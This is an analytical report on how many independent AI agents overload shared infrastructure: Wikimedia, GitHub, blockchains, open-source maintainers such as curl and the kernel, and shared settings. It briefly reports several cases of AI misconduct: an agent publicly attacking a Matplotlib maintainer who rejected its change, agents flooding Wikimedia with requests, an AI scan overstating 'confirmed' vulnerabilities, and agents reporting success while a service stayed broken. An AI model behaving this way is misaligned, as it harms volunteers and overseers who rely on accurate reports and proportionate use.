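*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested more capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Groups of three or four agents played for 30 to 100 rounds. This time the agents knew both the capacity and the number of players, and were told to win as often as possible.

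With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%. If all four agents drew on the system with the same probability, 50% would also produce the most wins for the group, so the agents did badly even by the standard in their instructions.

Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning. If *N* agents each ask with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

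*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The effect of correlated requests grows with the number of agents. Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 60 at once, and each requests it half the time. If they choose independently, demand has a standard deviation of 5 and exceeds 60 about 2% of the time. If the correlation between any two agents' requests is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16.5, and demand exceeds 60 about a quarter of the time, assuming it follows a bell curve. The similarity between models described earlier could therefore cause overload without raising average demand.

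The experiments offer little evidence that this happened, though. In one set of runs, three agents with the same personality prompt shared a capacity of 1. Overload ranged from 25% of rounds for agents told to be cautious to 89% for agents told to be optimistic, but the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated in all these groups. The simpler explanation is that the optimists asked too often. They requested capacity in about nine rounds out of ten, which would overload the system even if each agent chose independently.

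The evidence that larger models overload a shared resource more often is also weak. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed in more than model size, and they give no margins of error. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the finding. They sort agents by behaviour and place 19 of 20 agents from four-player runs with large models in a group whose members asked during an overload in 21% of rounds on average. An overload at capacity 2 requires at least three of the four agents to ask, so an overload rate of 72.5% implies that agents asked during an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same runs. The finding is therefore a hypothesis worth testing with more agents and current models.

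The games show that telling agents the capacity and the number of players does not ensure that they share well. But the games leave out much of what happens at a real server, where agents can queue, come back later or go elsewhere, and a single agent can send thousands of requests.

### Crawlers, agents and the sites they load

The longest real-world record of this kind of overload comes from AI crawlers, which collect web pages to train models or supply them with information. Most crawlers are an older kind of automated program rather than agents, but many companies run them, and they draw on the same servers.

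Wikipedia's parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, saw the bandwidth used to download images and video grow by 50% from January 2024 to early 2025, largely because of such crawlers. The Signpost (2025) reports that when many people watched a 90-minute video of Jimmy Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan at the same time, normal network traffic doubled and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour. The Foundation normally copes with such surges, but the crawlers had used up spare capacity, as in the queue example, so a load it could usually handle caused congestion.

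Crawlers also use more computing resources per visit than people do. They accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, but crawlers also fetch obscure ones, which have to come from its core data centre. Wikimedia Foundation slides from July 2025 also report crawlers on its bug tracker and code-review site, the kinds of pages that open-source projects have too. Techdirt names SourceHut, which hosts open-source projects, among the sites that have struggled with crawlers.

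Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026) reports that automated page views have risen continuously since early 2025 and that most automated activity places substantial demands on the Foundation's infrastructure. It gives no growth rate because many bots disguise themselves as people. A better detection system now catches more of them, but the Foundation cannot apply it to data more than 90 days old because it deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy.

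Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes agents that the Foundation believes OpenAI operated. They sent millions of requests to Wikimedia's public interfaces, crawled millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of searches on the query service for Wikidata, its database of facts. The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. Even if it did, the case covers only one developer's agents, and other users were also loading the service.

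GitHub is probably the best example of load from many deployers at once. In September 2026, its users and their agents uploaded code 3.35 billion times, 4.9 times as often as a year earlier, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. GitHub says a single upload can trigger thousands of reads by automated testing and security scanning. Kumari links the growth to AI agents but does not give their share.

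GitHub underestimated that growth. It began work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025 and concluded four months later that it needed a thirtyfold increase, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. That outage, on 17 August 2026, lasted almost eight hours. At one point, about 20% of requests to the website and API failed, as did about half of downloads. Campbell reports that a new traffic peak had caused capacity failures. Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026) counts eight incidents with degraded performance in October, though demand may not have caused all of them.

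GitHub belongs to Microsoft and added 4 million processor cores in 2026. The two volunteers cannot respond to a traffic peak that way.

### Trading bots on blockchains

Competing trading bots are closer to the library's situation in one respect, because unrelated owners run them indefinitely on a resource with fixed capacity. They are older automated programs, but blockchains record every transaction, so researchers can measure how much of the capacity the bots use.

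A blockchain processes transactions in blocks, and each block has room for a limited amount of computation, measured in units called gas. When someone makes a large trade, prices on different exchanges briefly diverge, and the first bot to buy on one and sell on another earns the difference. On many fast, low-fee blockchains, bots cannot see the trade before the block appears, so they send a constant stream of transactions that check prices and trade only if they find a gap.

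Flashbots' 2025 analysis *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes one such bot on the blockchain Base. In its example, a successful trade earned 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees, but for every success the bot sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. On several blockchains, bots like this used more than half of all gas and paid less than a tenth of the fees. From November 2024 to February 2025, Base added 11 million gas per second of capacity, and the bots used almost all of it. Capacity for other users then began to grow again, apparently because speculative trading had declined.

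*Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) explains why so many attempts can be rational. Suppose a trade worth *v* appears at a random point in a block that also contains *S* attempts by bots to capture it, and the first attempt after it wins. Each attempt has a 1/(*S* + 1) chance of winning. If an attempt costs *c*, bots keep adding attempts until the expected return on each, *v*/(*S* + 1), equals *c*, so *S* = *v*/*c* − 1. A trade worth 10 cents attracts 99 attempts when each costs a tenth of a cent, and 199 when the cost halves. Together, the bots spend almost all of the trade's value on attempts.

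Estimates of the bots' share vary. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* attributes 51% of gas on Base, 55% on Optimism and 7% on Arbitrum to this style of trading in early 2025, counting successful trades and failed attempts. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, a general-audience summary of the 2026 paper, puts the share at around a quarter on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. The studies use different definitions and periods. Flashbots, which has the highest general estimate, is promoting an auction system as the remedy.

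They also disagree about whether adding capacity can ever help. Flashbots argues that bots take up new capacity as fast as engineers add it. Data from Base partly support this, since bots' gas use grew 122-fold between March 2024 and April 2025, while everyone else's grew 11-fold. But in Category Labs' model, the bots' share levels off if ordinary demand grows along with capacity, because the number of profitable trades depends on how much other people trade. The number of tests a security agent could run is not limited in this way.

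Flashbots traced more than 80% of the wasteful transactions on Base to two operators. Two deployers with unbounded missions can therefore congest a resource that everyone else uses lightly.

Price made a large difference on Base, which introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it in steps. Over the following months, the bots' share fell from about 26% to below 9%, while other use held steady or grew. The volunteers' server is free, so the cost *c* of an attempt there is only what the deployer spends to produce it, unless the volunteers find a way to limit or charge for requests.

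## Overload of the people who maintain open-source software

The two volunteers could rent a faster server, but their free time in the evenings is limited. An agent can produce a bug report or a code change with little effort, and a person then has to find out whether the bug is real or the change is safe. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports Kubernetes and other widely used projects, warns that evaluating a single security report can take hours to days, even if there turns out to be no vulnerability. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation gives a figure of two to eight hours of unbudgeted time. He estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and says some now get hundreds at once.

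These reports are the best field evidence of what happens when many independent parties use AI tools on the same under-resourced infrastructure. The senders mostly don't know one another, and their tools run on several developers' models, but many senders are people using AI tools, not agents working unattended. Axios reports that OpenClaw lets almost anyone set up an agent that searches projects for flaws and files the reports itself. Many senders can't answer follow-up questions, which makes Robinson suspect that more people now use such agents. The number of reports that agents file on their own is unknown.

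### Invalid reports

The most detailed record comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. While curl still paid for reports, Stenberg said its security team had seven experienced maintainers, so the project is better staffed than the library in the example.

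In April 2019, curl began paying outsiders for reports of real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a company that runs such "bug bounties". The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog. In most years, over 15% of submissions turned out to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* (2026) reports that twenty submissions arrived in 21 days shortly before the bounty ended, seven of them within 16 hours, and that none of the twenty described a real vulnerability.

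Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports, and moved reporting to GitHub. He moved it back to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the bounty, partly because the team could not publish, label or privately discuss invalid reports on GitHub. People suggested charging a fee for each report, much as Base did for transactions. Stenberg preferred not to, because handling international payments and refund claims would mean more work and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

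It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped. Reports fell sharply in February, but Stenberg thought the move to GitHub might be part of the reason. Rewards alone can't explain why curl had so many reports, because comparable programmes that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling numbers over the same four quarters, according to HackerOne's figures. Axios reported that bad reports went mainly to the most popular projects. So bug hunters don't simply target the weakest defences, perhaps because a flaw in famous software brings more credit. That may protect a small library for a while.

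### Valid reports in larger numbers

From March 2026, the reports to curl were much better. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg (posting as bagder, 2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers of the Linux kernel, noticed the same shift that month. His experiments with AI had produced 60 patches, about two-thirds of which were correct after some cleanup.

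Maintainers can have more work when a larger share of the vulnerability reports they receive are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs 2 hours to check each report and another 10 hours for each real vulnerability, to write a fix, work out which versions contain the flaw and publish an advisory. The team would spend 25 hours a week on ten reports if 5% were real, and 70 hours a week on twenty reports if 15% were real.

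Both the number of reports to curl and the share that were real rose. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which summarises an April post by Stenberg, reports that volume had doubled again and that about 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities. On 14 May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By the end of May, it averaged more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg expected curl to publish thirty vulnerabilities before the middle of the year and at least sixty by the end, compared with the 87 that the bounty had produced in nearly seven years.

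Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on these reports, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In June he apologised to contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their changes, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*.

The increase at the kernel was steeper. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* relays figures from Willy Tarreau, a long-standing maintainer, who said the kernel's private security list received two to three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026. If the daily figure holds all week, that is between 12 and 35 times as many. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's instructions for reporting bugs, Tarreau (2026) said that most of the extra reports should have been filed as ordinary bugs.

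CNCF expects the backlog to shift from maintainers sorting reports, to maintainers writing and releasing fixes, and then to users installing them. Writing and releasing fixes was already becoming a bottleneck at Kubernetes, which has more sophisticated procedures than most projects.

### A month without reports

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and other posts from that period. He was worried that a month's worth of reports would arrive when the form reopened on 3 August. The first came after 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, one of them a real vulnerability, as Stenberg wrote in an email collected with *[Daniel's week] August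 1, 2026*. The rate was still low a week later.

Few senders seem to have saved up their findings for August, so closing the form apparently prevented many reports instead of just delaying them. This is the opposite of a retry storm, in which senders repeat failed requests and add to the load. It's unclear whether the missing reports would have described real flaws, or whether attackers found any of those flaws in the meantime. The lull may also have been particular to curl, because Stenberg saw little slowdown on the other security teams he belongs to.

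The relief was short. curl's maintainers had to stop assessing reports a few days before their September release, according to *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Later that month, in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded and expected no decrease for several months.

### Many tools, the same bugs

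On 17 May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. In the same post, he complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that a fix already existed (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026). Stenberg had also written about duplicates in an April post, describing very detailed ones as a sign that AI had helped to write the reports (reproduced in Flus, 2026).

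A small model shows why similar tools produce so many duplicates. Suppose a program contains *D* bugs, and each of *K* agents independently finds any given bug with probability *f*. If every agent reports everything it finds, the maintainers can expect

reports = *KDf*

distinct bugs = *D*(1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ)

The term (1 − *f*)ᴷ is the chance that every agent misses a given bug. With 50 bugs, ten agents and a 30% chance of finding each bug, the maintainers get 150 reports about 49 different bugs, so about 101 are duplicates. The first agent's 15 reports are all new. An eleventh agent would add another 15 reports but, on average, only 0.4 new bugs. Its deployer can't know this if the reports are private.

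The number of duplicates depends heavily on how the chances of discovery are distributed. The table shows three cases in which ten agents send 150 reports in total.

| Bugs in the program | Distinct bugs found | Duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 bugs, each with a 30% chance of discovery | 49 | 101 |
| 25 easy bugs (55%) and 25 hard ones (5%) | 35 | 115 |
| 1,000 bugs, each with a 1.5% chance of discovery | 140 | 10 |

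The second case is probably closest to what happens when tools are similar, because similar tools tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones. In the third case, bugs are so numerous and so hard to find that the agents rarely report the same one.

Not everyone accepts that duplicates are a problem. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to oss-security, a mailing list about security flaws in open-source software, ROI AI (2026) reported seeing little evidence of them. This contributor, writing from a sales address, had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicates. That could happen in a program like the third one in the table. But a sender whose report arrives first doesn't see the later copies, and an overloaded project may not have replied. Torvalds's account is better evidence because it describes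 everything that reached the kernel's list, though he gave no count.

ROI AI also argued that duplicates help maintainers decide what to fix first. The model partly supports this. In the second case, each easy bug gets 5.5 reports on average, while each hard bug that anyone finds gets about 1.2. The number of copies therefore indicates which flaws an attacker with a similar tool would probably find next, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a flaw could do. Maintainers also have to recognise the copies before they can count them. If that takes 20 minutes per duplicate, the 101 duplicates in the first case would take about 34 hours.

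In Anthropic's search experiment, the agents with a forum found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or 57%. Duplicates were therefore common among the separate agents' finds. The two searches had only 12 finds in common, but the overlap could not have exceeded 21.

The separate agents also had little chance of matching the half of the forum group's finds that lay outside their assigned code. Each had its own part to search, so it didn't repeat the others' work. The agents with the forum could see one another's findings, and Anthropic had another agent check that each submission was valid and new. The published totals therefore don't show how often agents with neither assigned sections nor a forum would report the same flaw. To measure that, someone would have to give unconnected agents the same code and count every report before removing duplicates.

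### What the bugs are worth

Some of the flaws that AI tools find are serious. In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's new scanner for open-source software to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer during a file upload. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely, but the curl team still brought its next release forward by two weeks. The team had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021.

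The tools have also found old bugs and large numbers of minor ones. An earlier curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Before valid reports began arriving in large numbers, two companies' AI tools had produced a list of 809 potential problems in curl. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real, and the team fixed them, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Someone also had to rule out the other nearly 700.

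Most of curl's confirmed vulnerabilities are of low or medium severity. Stenberg complains that AI tools try strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. He thinks treating the resulting faults as vulnerabilities protects nobody and makes work for security teams around the world, who have to check whether they need to update. He would like to reject more of these reports, but he can't ignore a true vulnerability, however minor. If the curl project refuses to assign it a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), someone else can.

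Even a successful refusal takes work. In December 2025, curl's maintainers fixed a reported problem but classed it as an ordinary bug. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June, and they gave much the same answer each time. It ruled in their favour on 24 June. Two volunteers with no experience of the dispute process might well have given in.

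The searches are probably worthwhile for curl, since attackers can use the same tools and Stenberg urges projects to scan their code. But a few people do most of the work that benefits everyone who uses the software. Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. Only paying customers could get security support during the July pause, but no new company signed up.

### Filing rules and open channels

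Several projects have tried to make people who report bugs do more of the work. The kernel's maintainers now require concise, plain-text reports with a verified reproducer (a working demonstration that triggers the bug). GitHub also requires a working demonstration in reports about its own products, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub closes reports in categories it has already ruled out, which can damage the sender's reputation score on HackerOne.

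CNCF suggests that each project publish a threat model, which describes the attacks its software should resist and what doesn't count as a vulnerability. People running scanners should have the scanners read it, and a person should review every report before sending it. Stenberg asks that reports open with a short paragraph written by a human, partly because anyone who can't write one probably doesn't understand the flaw.

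*AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* claims that requiring a reproducer cuts bad reports tenfold, but cites no data. Agents can also write reproducers, which aren't always honest or useful. CNCF has seen some that don't compile, and describes others that attack a copy of the project's code instead of the project itself. A maintainer has to run or read such a reproducer to find out that it doesn't demonstrate a bug in the project.

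Bans take less of maintainers' time. curl bans people who submit AI-generated junk, and Matplotlib and Ghostty reject AI reports. (After a Matplotlib maintainer turned down one agent's contribution, the agent published a blog post attacking him.) But a ban may not stop the next bad report, because most people who report vulnerabilities to curl have never contacted the project before, so it usually has no record to judge them by.

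Reporting bugs publicly is a more direct way to prevent duplicate reports. Maintainers traditionally keep a vulnerability secret under an embargo until they have a fix. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security that he was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with language models, assuming others could easily find them too. In the first case in the table, once one agent has found a bug, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other nine will find it too. Secrecy would then protect users only if attackers were less likely than other researchers to run the same search.

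The kernel's maintainers now handle AI-found bugs in public by default. If every sender in the first case checked a public list before filing, the 150 reports would fall to 49. In practice, some senders would still file duplicates because they reported at the same moment or described the same bug too differently to notice the match.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has also handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the less serious flaws before users receive a fix.

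AI could also sort the reports. ROI AI called this "trivial and extremely effective" but gave no figures. Curl's experience suggests that maintainers can't yet rely on a model's own verdict. In May, a scan with Claude Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and concluded that only one was real.

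## Contradictory changes to the same system

With a bigger server and more helpers, the two volunteers could handle the load, but the agents could still spoil each other's work. Suppose the volunteers tire of reviewing and let all four agents edit the test server's settings and documentation directly. One agent can then erase another's edit by saving over it. Two agents can keep changing a setting in opposite directions, or rely on incompatible assumptions about a shared tool. In each case, both agents' logs may show only successful changes.

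The evidence comes from laboratory experiments with AI agents and from older automated programs in real-world use. It does not yet include cases of AI agents from different deployers making contradictory changes on the open internet.

### Lost updates

Suppose a settings file on the test server is at version 7. The security agent reads it and prepares to block an unsafe download source. The modernising agent reads the same version and prepares to add a newer compiler. The security agent saves its changes at 10:05. At 10:20 the modernising agent saves its own copy, which is version 7 plus the compiler. This overwrites the security agent's changes and removes the block, although nobody decided to remove it.

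In an example from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, one agent speeds up a function in a file while another repairs a different function in the same file, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Programmers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the pattern formally: two agents read an item at version *v*, and both save on the assumption that it is still at version *v*, without reading it again after the first save. This definition applies whether the result is good or bad. If both agents had added the same compiler, for example, nothing would have been lost.

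A system can prevent lost updates by refusing any save based on an old version. Git, the version-control software behind most code-hosting sites, normally does this when two people change the same branch. A plain settings file on a server has no such check. According to *S-Bus*, three popular frameworks for building groups of agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) also have no rules about which agent may write to shared text.

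The problem is as old as shared databases, but agents make it more likely because they are slow. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model may reason for seconds or minutes, while its tools act in milliseconds. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, *r* times a day on average. If an agent saves *T* days after reading the file, the chance that it has missed at least one change is

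1 − exp(−*rT*)

If a system changes six times a day, an ordinary program that reads and saves within a tenth of a second has a 1 in 144,000 chance of missing a change. An agent that thinks for ten minutes between reading and saving has a 4% chance. An always-on agent that works from the previous day's notes will almost certainly have missed something.

### Acting on outdated information

An agent can do this kind of damage without overwriting anything. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a file of functions and writes new code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the function. Because the agents have changed different files, Git would combine their work without reporting a conflict, and the new code would fail when someone ran it.

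*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a laboratory experiment on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. Another had to prepare a trial copy of one of the services, using whatever version that service was running.

The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second agent checked the version before the repair. The second agent therefore built its copy on the bad version, while the repair agent fixed only the original three services. In its final check, the repair agent saw the new copy but judged it outside its task. Both agents reported success. The trial copy had no visitors yet, so nothing raised an alarm.

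If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version. This suggests testing for such failures by asking whether the agents could have produced the same result by working one after the other, in any order. If not, the overlap caused the problem.

Uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials on ten tasks in which they worked on the same things. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks with a lot of overlap, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents would conflict in ordinary use.

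Databases have long had ways to prevent this, but these methods work poorly for agents. A lock makes other agents wait until one has finished with an item. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, agents with locks got stuck waiting for each other 0.81 times per trial, and worked only 4% faster than if they had taken turns. Another method lets all the agents work freely, but makes an agent start again if something it read has changed. This was 7% slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Both methods also require a system that all the agents go through, which the four agents at the library don't have.

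Agents can also work on separate copies and combine them later. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment called CAID in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, agents sharing one copy scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. Extra agents therefore helped only if they had their own copies. But a live server is hard to copy, and combining the copies can still produce code that doesn't work.

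### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Outdated information also caused a major failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. For more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025, customers in its Northern Virginia region had trouble with one service or another. The programs responsible were ordinary automation, all run by AWS.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the records other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database service. One program regularly produces new plans for these records, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply them independently. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

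That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its older one. It had passed the check earlier, but the result was now out of date. The clean-up deleted this older plan, and with it every address in the record. After that, none of the copies could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

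All three copies had the same owner and purpose. AWS's engineers could examine every program involved, but they still took 50 minutes to identify the source and more than two and a half hours to restore the records. At the library, each deployer would have only its own agent's log.

During the recovery, AWS's automation put new servers into use before their network connections were ready, so the servers alternately failed and passed their health checks. The automation removed equipment after each failure and brought it back after each success, which put more load on the checking system and delayed further checks. Engineers ended this by turning off some of the automatic removals. AWS promised to limit how much capacity the automation could remove after such failures.

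### Corrections that add up

Limiting the size of corrections helps because several agents can overcorrect together even if each would be fine alone. Suppose the test server should reserve 100 gigabytes for stored files but currently reserves 90. At each step, an agent measures the error and corrects it by *k* times its size. After one step,

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

With *k* = 1.2, the agent goes slightly too far each time, but the error shrinks to a fifth of its previous size and changes direction. The setting soon settles at 100. If two such agents read the setting at the same time and both correct it,

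new error = (1 − 2*k*) × old error

With *k* = 1.2, the error changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step, even though both agents have the same target value.

| Step | One agent (GB) | Two agents at once (GB) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 102.0 | 114.0 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 100.1 | 127.4 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 61.6 |

Agents that make smaller corrections have the same problem when there are enough of them. If *n* identical agents each correct a fraction *k* of the error at each step, the setting settles only if *nk* is less than 2. When each agent corrects half the error, one agent gradually brings the setting to its target and two reach it in a single step. With four, the setting swings back and forth by the same amount indefinitely, and with five the swings grow.

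If the two agents with *k* = 1.2 took turns and measured the setting again before each correction, the error would shrink to 4% of its previous size each round. The problem comes from correcting the same error twice. A single agent can also do this if it repeats a correction before the first one has taken effect.

Agents with different targets for the same setting can keep changing it indefinitely while its value stays within bounds. Suppose the cost-cutting agent's target is 80 gigabytes and the modernising agent's is 120. If they take turns and each sets its own target, the reservation alternates between 80 and 120. If they act at the same time and each corrects half the gap between the current value and its target, the reservation settles at 100. From then on, one agent subtracts 10 at every step and the other adds 10. Neither reaches its target, and anyone who watches only the setting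 sees nothing wrong. This can happen even if the agents don't know about each other and don't intend sabotage.

This model leaves out the possibility that a capable agent might check the setting's history and stop changing it back. But the agent would have to work out why someone had undone its change. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by a Cisco vice president, argues that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent made a change deliberately or by mistake. Restoring the old value is right if the change was a mistake but harmful if it was deliberate, and the two cases can look identical in a log. The piece illustrates this with an invented outage, so it isn't evidence that agents get this wrong.

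### The Amazon book-price loop

Two programs can also drive a number to absurd levels when neither has a target for it. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of the developmental biology textbook *The Making of a Fly*. He checked the prices every day and worked out the sellers' rules, which he explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post preserved in the AI Incident Database.

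Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, just enough to be cheaper. Several hours later, the second seller set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

or about 27% a day. At that rate, prices double about every three days, and a price of $135 reaches $23.7 million in a little over seven weeks. Any mark-up above about 0.17% by the second seller would have made the prices rise indefinitely, only more slowly.

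Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. The first seller probably wanted the lowest price. Eisen thought the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if someone placed an order, so it needed a margin over the first seller's price. Each rule made sense if the other price stayed fixed. Neither program had an upper limit that would have caught the error.

The price of the more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. The second seller's price soon fell to $134.97, because the second seller's program still based its price on the first seller's.

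This case happened in real use, the two programs had independent owners, and their rules are clear enough to check. But the programs were much simpler than today's agents, and the loop did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. A similar loop that controlled how many servers an agent rents would cost its deployer money every day.

### Two controllers on one mobile network

Some mobile networks let an operator run control programs from several suppliers on the same equipment. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested two such programs in a laboratory, on a working network with a simulated radio link. Two users shared the cell's 51 blocks of capacity.

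One program, the latency agent, protected the first user from delays by adding 2 blocks to that user's quota if data took more than 18 milliseconds to arrive. The other, the energy agent, controlled a cap on the whole cell's capacity. If less than 72% of the capped capacity was in use, it lowered the cap by 2 blocks to save power. Neither agent had any information about the other.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe how this can become a loop. The latency agent raises the quota to create spare capacity, which the energy agent treats as waste, so it lowers the cap. Delays then grow, and the latency agent asks for more. Both agents act every 5 seconds, but a change takes about 7 seconds to show up in their measurements, so they can repeat a correction before seeing the effect of the first.

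In five runs with both agents, the cap varied by 8.4 blocks on average once the network had settled. Adding an arbiter to decide which of the agents' changes go through reduced the variation to 0.4 blocks. With the latency agent alone, the cap didn't change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the agents' interaction causes the instability.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the latency agent can't change the cap, so the cap would have stayed still in that agent's solo runs regardless. Running the energy agent alone would have been a better test, since it might well have moved the cap by itself as traffic rose and fell, but the experiment included no such runs.

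The evidence for a repeating loop is also weak. Each run included two periods of heavy traffic. From the start of the second one, the difference between the cap's highest and lowest values was 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. A single step by the energy agent is 2 blocks. By Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's own formula, a lasting oscillation in this set-up would span at least 4 blocks, and only one run reached that.

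The second user's connection fell below the promised speed most often when the latency agent ran alone, in 55% of measurements, compared with 40% when both agents ran and 0.6% when neither did. The first user's delays exceeded the target more than 80% of the time in every set-up, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute to the simulated radio. Both agents followed fixed rules, so the results do not show whether agents based on language models would notice the conflict and adapt.

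Better timing wouldn't help if the agents' goals conflict. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated power grid in which two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a say in how the same batteries were used. One agent had to keep costs down, which favored using the stored electricity in the evening, when prices were high. The other had to maintain emergency reserves, which favored charging the batteries at the same hour.

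These agents had to negotiate before anything happened to the batteries. In one trial, they talked directly and agreed within five rounds. In another, a fixed procedure calculated a compromise after each round, and they still disagreed after ten rounds. The reserve agent kept making smaller concessions and never accepted that the batteries should discharge. The agents at the library have no negotiation step, so they could discover such a disagreement only by finding that a setting had changed.

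### Different assumptions about shared tools

Agents may also disagree about what a shared tool or folder is for. Suppose the test server has a folder named "cache", and the data-collecting agent needs space, so it stores a month's worth of examples there. The cost-cutting agent empties the folder every Sunday because a cache normally holds only temporary copies, and it deletes the examples, although neither agent has made an unreasonable assumption.

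Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a broader version of this problem. Tool-space interference occurs when tools or agents that are reasonable by themselves make the overall work less effective when present together, which may mean that it takes more steps, costs more or fails. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard that lets agents use outside tools through programs called MCP servers.

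Microsoft gives the example of a group of agents that can reach GitHub through a web browser, a command line or an MCP server. If one agent switches to another branch in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. An agent that uses the command line may then edit a different version of the code from the one the first agent sees. Permission to use the MCP server doesn't carry over to the browser either.

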